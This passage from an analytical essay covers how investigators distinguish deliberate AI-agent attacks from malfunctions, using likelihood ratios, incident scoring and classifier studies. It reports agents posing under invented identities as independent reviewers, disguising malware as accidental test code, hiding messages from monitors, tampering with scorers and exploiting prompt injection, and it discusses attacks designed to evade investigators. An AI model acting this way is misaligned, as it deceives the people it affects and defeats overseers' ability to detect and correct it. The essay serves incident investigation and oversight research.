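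When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent posted from a second invented identity, posing as an independent reviewer who had found the code safe. Willison describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that summarizes the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to delay the second comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It chose the timing for its effect on a reader, which a fault could not do.

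The agent also tried to pass the attack off as a fault. It edited earlier posts, rewrote part of the code's history and described the malware as an accidental leftover from development. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent used the second identity to present this explanation as independently verified. The maintainer rejected the code anyway.

AISI's evidence contradicts the excuse that the malicious code was test code left behind by accident. The investigators found three successive versions of the code, including one designed not to run during the project's automated checks. Developers do leave test code behind by accident, so the excuse was plausible enough to need checking, but nobody would accidentally revise forgotten code or design it to avoid inspection.

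### Why it happened, and whom the agent deceived

AISI's account gives four contributing factors:

- The agent was persistent and kept looking for routes that its operators had not intended.
- The task was hard, and errors in some prompts made it seem impossible to solve within the permitted scope.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran.
- Nobody had specifically told the agent not to use the internet in this way or to avoid manipulating people.

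According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, the technical report lists five possible factors, including AISI's decision to disable some of the developers' safeguards. Gooding notes that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt wrongly listed the intended starting target as off limits. But AISI says the prompt errors don't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs agents acted this way despite having the instructions they needed.

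The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from the prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in the same article, puts more weight on the fact that agents repeatedly chose unauthorized routes when they seemed useful.

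These views agree that the agents were pursuing a goal, but differ over how much the agents' choices reveal beyond the instructions. Deceiving the maintainer shows that the attack was purposeful, but not that the agent expected AISI to object, since professional security testers often hide from a company's staff with its managers' permission. Hiding from AISI would be much better evidence that the agent expected an objection. The clearest candidate is its use of Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. But AISI says the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. The Tor traffic also set off AISI's alarm.

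AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agent knew the people were real. If the agent thought they were characters in a test, it still meant to deceive them, but the deception would be weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive real people.

A similar uncertainty led Anthropic to misjudge an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In July, Anthropic described this and two other incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. It later revised that explanation. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic says the environment offered clear evidence that the model was on the real internet, and that its actions were consistent with knowing this.

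Investigators can make this mistake without anyone staging a fault. In this case the misconfiguration was real, and the model's statements were consistent with its having been fooled. Investigators can easily blame a real fault close to the harm for an agent's choices, especially when they already know about the fault.

### Attacks designed to look like faults

The hardest case is a capable system that makes its attack look like a malfunction from the start. It might avoid every sign of an attack that it expects investigators to look for, so finding none would be much less reassuring.

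Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signature appears in 2% of malfunctions, 80% of undisguised attacks and 10% of disguised ones, where it appears only when the attacker slips up. If half of all attacks are disguised, the signature appears in 45% of attacks (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%). The likelihood ratio is then 0.45 ÷ 0.02 = 22.5 when the signature is present and 0.55 ÷ 0.98 = 0.56 when it is absent. The last two columns of the table assume an attack and a malfunction were equally likely beforehand.

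| Share of attacks that are disguised | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent | Chance of attack if present | Chance of attack if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.20 | 98% | 17% |
| Half | 22.5 | 0.56 | 96% | 36% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 0.85 | 89% | 46% |
| All | 5 | 0.92 | 83% | 48% |

As disguise becomes more common, the absence of a signature becomes almost useless as evidence against an attack. In the bottom row, it lowers the chance of an attack only from 50% to 48%. Finding a signature still raises the chance to 83%, because even careful attackers leave one by mistake more often than faults produce one.

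This depends on malfunctions rarely producing the signature. Suppose persistence appeared in 20% of malfunctions but, because attackers avoided it, in only 10% of attacks. The likelihood ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5, so persistence would be evidence of a malfunction. A reviewer invented by the code's author would still be strong evidence of an attack, because malfunctions hardly ever produce one.

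Nobody knows what share of attacks are disguised, and counting the known cases would underestimate it. Suppose investigators recognize 90% of undisguised attacks and 10% of disguised ones. If their files contain nine undisguised attacks and one disguised attack, there were probably about ten of each. Disguised attacks would then make up 10% of the files but about half of all attacks.

An attacker could also plant false signatures, for example to blame someone else. These would mislead investigators about who was responsible, but they would still be evidence of a goal, because framing someone requires intent.

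The more closely an attack imitates a fault, the less it can respond to what it finds. A fake retry loop has to keep to its schedule and slow down when it gets an answer, even if the attacker would do better by acting differently. This limits an attacker who has to search an unfamiliar network much more than one whose plan needs only one harmful act, such as deleting a database.

Investigators can test a supposed fault by recreating the conditions said to produce it. If the damage doesn't recur, the fault is a less likely explanation, though they may have missed one of the conditions. If it does recur, the fault could have caused the damage, but an attacker may have triggered the fault or used it as cover. For example, reproducing the overload that stopped OpenAI's Artifactory server on July 4 would not have shown that agents had gained administrator access to the server in June.

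## How accurate are judgments that combine these patterns?

No study seems to have measured how often investigators are right when they combine several signatures into one verdict. They are probably overconfident, because signatures tend to appear together, and several that share a cause provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

### Multiplying the ratios

Suppose a program persisted after a block, adapted to obstacles, took resources its task didn't need and seemed to hide its actions. If these patterns had likelihood ratios of 3, 4, 2 and 5 (all figures in this example are invented), their product would be 120, and an investigator who started with a 10% probability of an attack would end with 93%.

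The multiplication is correct only if the signatures are independent given each explanation. Attacks that persist must be no more likely than other attacks to adapt, and the same must be true of malfunctions. Malfunctions usually don't meet this condition because they vary so much. A retry loop persists but rarely adapts. A capable agent that has misunderstood its instructions may do both, and it may also collect whatever it thinks it needs and give false reports about its work.

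Suppose such confused agents make up 20% of malfunctions:

| Signature | Attacks | Confused agents | Other faults | All malfunctions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 60% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 3 |
| Adaptation | 80% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Extra resources | 40% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 2 |
| Apparent concealment | 50% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The four ratios are the same as before. If the signatures are independent within each group, the probabilities of seeing all four are

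P(all four | attack) = 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.096

P(all four | malfunction) = 0.2 × (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30) + 0.8 × (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.05) = 0.01155

The combined ratio is 0.096 ÷ 0.01155, or about 8.3 instead of 120, and the probability of an attack is 48% instead of 93%. Adding the signatures one at a time shows where the rest went:

| Signature added | Ratio alone | Ratio given the earlier signatures | Running total |
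|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adaptation | 4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Extra resources | 2 | 1.03 | 4.9 |
| Apparent concealment | 5 | 1.7 | 8.3 |

When a system has already persisted and adapted, seeing it take extra resources barely helps to distinguish an attack from a malfunction. This is because 96% of the malfunctions that both persist and adapt are confused agents, and in this example confused agents take extra resources as often as attackers do.

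The ratio can be higher if the signatures tend to occur together in attacks, since a skilled attacker may show all four more often than we would calculate by multiplying their separate rates. But only 40% of attacks take extra resources, so at most 40% can show all four signatures, and the ratio can't exceed about 35 (0.40 ÷ 0.01155).

Once a confused agent is the only serious alternative to an attack, the most useful evidence is the kind a confused agent would rarely leave. Suppose 30% of attackers write that an action is forbidden and then take it, 3% of confused agents do so, and systems with other faults never do. Finding this behavior would raise the combined ratio from 8.3 to about 83, and the probability of an attack to 90%.

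The calculation treats an attack and a confused agent as alternatives, but an agent can have a goal and also be confused about its situation, as OpenAI's agents were about the scorer. Alejandro Wainstock made a related point in reply to researchers who had replicated a study by Wainstock's group: removing ambiguity should remove a behavior that the ambiguity triggers, but that doesn't necessarily rule out scheming. A rerun with clearer instructions may therefore show what triggered the behavior without showing whether the agent had a goal.

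### Scoring incidents from social media

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, made judgments of this kind on a large scale, starting with 3,391,950 posts from X dated October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. An AI model, instructed to keep borderline posts, narrowed these to 183,420. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence of scheming or related behavior. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents. This count is not limited to scheming, because related behavior includes disobedience without concealment.

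A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that makes mundane explanations less plausible than a scheming-related one. The model also had instructions to choose the lower score when two seemed to fit, and to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. These rules guard against identifying scheming too readily, but the threshold, taken literally, could still admit a case with only a 55% chance of being scheming-related. Most of the incidents were at or just above the threshold, with 516 scoring exactly 5, 152 scoring 6, 29 scoring 7 and one scoring 8.

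In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later released its instructions, which had not told it to do this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues interpret the post as a manipulative attempt to get the code accepted. That is plausible, because the post followed the rejection and put pressure on the person who could reverse it. But a model trained on human writing could also have produced the post by imitating an aggrieved programmer, rather than as a means of getting the code accepted.

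To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their scores using a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two experts scored 0.70 against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of nine models. This is a respectable result, but beating the human figure is less impressive than it sounds because the consensus was usually the average of two ratings. An average is easier to match than one person's rating, since individual quirks partly cancel out.

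The statistic is also a poor measure of whether raters agree on which side of the threshold a post falls. It squares the differences between ratings, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement, even though one point, from 4 to 5, is enough to cross the threshold. If chance alone would produce an average squared difference of 10, two raters could differ by one point on every post and still score 0.90.

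The experts and the model could agree and still be wrong, since they saw the same posts and could misread them in the same way. Even a low rate of false alarms would matter, because only about 0.5% of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave one screened post in 400 such a score, those errors would account for about 450 of the 895 high-scoring posts. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

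Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that distinguishing scheming from malfunction is perhaps the most fundamental challenge in interpreting their data. An agent that deletes files against a user's wishes may have a conflicting objective, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The more severe harms were especially hard to attribute to scheming. In one case, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. The agent could have done this while trying only to clear the cache.

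They expect mundane explanations to become less plausible for some behaviors as models improve. This seems right for simple misreadings of instructions. It is less clear for long tasks, because *The Hot Mess of AI* found that failures became more incoherent the longer models worked, and because a more capable agent can do more while confused.

Whether "default to mundane error" is a good rule depends on what the judgment is for. It suits a researcher counting incidents, who wants few false alarms. Someone deciding whether to disconnect an agent has to weigh the harm of missing an attack against the harm of interrupting a harmless run. If the first is 19 times as great, it makes sense to disconnect the agent whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 5%.

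### Classifiers for power grids and pipelines

Power grid engineers have worked on a similar problem for years, because a short circuit and a cyberattack can produce similar readings. *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination* argues that operators are less certain when judging attacks because attackers try to deceive them about the state of the grid. Researchers therefore train classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort new cases.

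A widely used dataset comes from a small test grid built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The grid has two generators, two transmission lines and four circuit breakers, and each breaker is controlled by a device that also takes electrical measurements. Of the 78,377 samples, 55,663 come from attacks and 22,714 from natural events such as faults and maintenance. The attacks include false measurements, unauthorized commands to open breakers, and changes to protective settings.

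Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba (2026), in *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids*, trained a classifier to tell attacks from natural events, and it was right about 94% of the time. A program that always answered "attack" would have been right 71% of the time, so a fairer measure is macro-F1, which averages performance on attacks and natural events with equal weight. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.92 out of 1. It used only about 27 of the electrical measurements and none of the security logs.

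The classifier's average scores imply that it caught about 98% of attacks but also labeled about 16% of natural events as attacks. An attack is therefore about six times as likely as a natural event to trigger an alarm. That makes an alarm useful evidence, but if only one disturbance in 1,000 on a real grid were an attack, about 0.6% of alarms would be correct. An all-clear is more informative, because natural events are about 36 times as likely as attacks to get one.

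These figures come from pooling all the samples and dividing them at random, so the training and test samples came from the same recordings. *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (Rashid, Hira and colleagues, 2026) kept whole files of recordings out of training, and none of its models scored above 0.45 on macro-F1. The two results are not directly comparable, because Rashid and colleagues sorted events into five classes instead of two. They also note that the false measurements imitate real faults by design, and they did not determine how much each difficulty lowered the scores. Still, a classifier that does very well on a random division of the data may do much worse on recordings it has never seen.

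Their results also show that overlapping evidence can add little. The best type of classifier they tried had an average score of 0.439 with data from three of the four measuring devices, and 0.440 with data from all four and the security logs.

A classifier can do even worse against a kind of attack that was missing from its training data. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A False Sense of Security?*, using traffic from a gas pipeline test system that covered 35 types of attack in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data and checked whether three existing classifiers still detected it. For attacks that sent malicious changes to the system's settings, one classifier's detection rate fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. However, two of the three classifiers still caught nearly every attack in one of the omitted categories.

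One group of attacks, all of which sent false pressure readings, helps explain the failures. Two sent absurd values, such as 0 or a number with more than 30 digits, while another sent values mostly within the normal range. When the classifiers had not trained on that last attack, they detected far fewer of its false readings. They had mostly learned what certain attacks looked like rather than how the pipeline normally behaved.

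The same weakness would probably be worse in a classifier for AI agents. Industrial equipment repeats the same exchanges on a regular schedule, so its normal behavior should be easier to learn. Agents do something different on almost every task, and their methods can change within days. A classifier trained on the text-file messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May would not have been trained to detect messages in folder names in July.

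An attacker can also exploit how a classifier gathers evidence. Rashid and colleagues trained a program to choose which sources of evidence to read and when to stop. On data from a digital electrical substation, blanking out the first source it read cut its score from 0.77 to 0.40. They warn that someone who forged that source might cause such a program to stop before it reached the evidence that would reveal the attack. A human investigator who always starts with the same log and stops at the first good explanation can be misled in the same way.

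In *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 classifiers on simulated measurements that arrived in real time. They concluded that accuracy on stored data alone doesn't reliably show whether a classifier is ready for the field.

### Seeing purpose, and missing it

People readily see purpose where there is none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked 34 of them to write down what happened. Only one gave an almost entirely geometrical description. Nearly all the others described living beings, usually people, and many told a story about a fight or a chase.

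The shapes had no goals, though the people who animated them did. An investigator who reads that a program "tried" one server, "gave up" and "went after" another may likewise see goals that the program doesn't have, especially if it was only following its failover settings.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming has been prone to this mistake. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers recorded such successes without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. One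 16-sign "sentence" from Nim was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in studies of AI: a reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories, and language that assumes models have beliefs and intentions. One study of AI models playing chess counted an unexpected move as a possible hack because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move may just be a mistake. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

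They also suggest retelling alarming experiments with a harmless story. In some experiments, such as those on shutdown, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions and describe its wavering as resistance. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another was better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that dangerous. An investigator could likewise rerun an incident with a harmless story. If the behavior still appears, a general difficulty with conflicting instructions becomes a more likely explanation.

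A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized studies agreed that controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, but argued that a single case can prove that a behavior is possible or refute a claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher firmly rejected the complaint about using words for beliefs and desires, saying they are accurate if the model plays a character that has them. Another commenter added that deception can't be defined without such words, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself.

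The argument for using single cases is sound, and it suits incident investigations because investigators are trying to establish what happened once, not how often it happens. But they still need controls to estimate how often a malfunction would produce the same pattern. A cautious investigator can also record the action first and the interpretation separately, so that a statement like "The agent sent the same request to three servers" remains true if the explanation changes.

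*Lessons from a Chimp*, published a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, objected among other things that researchers wrote elaborate fictional scenarios that steered models toward bad behavior. That objection is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked a real company without such a script, but controls are just as necessary as before.

People can also miss a real purpose, as when OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test in June, and when Anthropic at first blamed one of its incidents mostly on faulty test software. In both cases an innocent explanation was partly true, which may have made it easier to stop investigating.

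AI reviewers can make the same mistake. METR used one to examine the change to a Hugging Face project that an agent had labeled as network diagnostics, and the reviewer did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

Careful reviewers can get very different totals depending on the definition they use. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents in its collection showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, because they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. The difference is nearly 400 agents in a collection of about 1,300 transcripts. METR thinks the 20% figure is probably too low, because the AI classifier seems to have applied its criteria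 narrowly.

Choosing between the two definitions requires knowing what share of malfunctioning agents would meet each one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% would meet the strict definition and 10% the loose one. The likelihood ratio would then be 20 for the strict definition (20% ÷ 1%) and 5 for the loose one (50% ÷ 10%), even though the loose one catches more of the agents that wanted to tamper.

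### Records that would help

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs of AI agents' activity, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agents used. Several of these records would help distinguish attacks from malfunctions.

| Record | What it can help decide |
|---|---|
| Instructions, and outside information the agent received | Whether it knew about a restriction before breaking it |
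| Written reasoning and actions, with times | Whether a suspicious step came before or after the event that supposedly explains it |
| Inputs and outputs of the surrounding software | Whether that software lost or altered a message |
| Tool errors, and the tool's state before and after use | Whether the agent was reacting to a broken tool |
| How the agent gained access to a tool | Whether someone gave it the access or it took the access itself |
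| Exact model version, settings and change history | Whether a rerun reproduces the behavior |

Ezell and colleagues give an example where such records might have identified the cause. In 2025 security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request, or it may have recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The public information isn't enough to tell which happened, but the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's reasoning might be.

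Companies also need to keep the records long enough. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that companies can extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage for agents in risky settings. As an example of practice at the time, they cite Anthropic's default of 30 days, with up to two years for detected policy violations. Under a 30-day limit, OpenAI's records of the notes its agents left in early May would have been deleted before Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been broken into. Full logs can contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted versions in incident reports and giving investigators more complete ones when necessary.

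For serious incidents, they also recommend giving investigators secure access to the same version of the model. OpenAI locked away the main model from the July attack, but a company could keep such a model in isolation and still allow supervised reruns.

A likelihood ratio compares how often a signature appears in attacks with how often it appears in malfunctions, and records of attacks can supply only the first rate. Developers could help estimate the second by keeping a random sample of ordinary failed runs, including harmless ones, and having reviewers check them for the same signatures. If a signature appeared in none of 300 sampled malfunctions, its true rate among malfunctions would very likely be below 1%. If it also appeared in 30% of known attacks, investigators could give it a ratio of at least 30 with some confidence.
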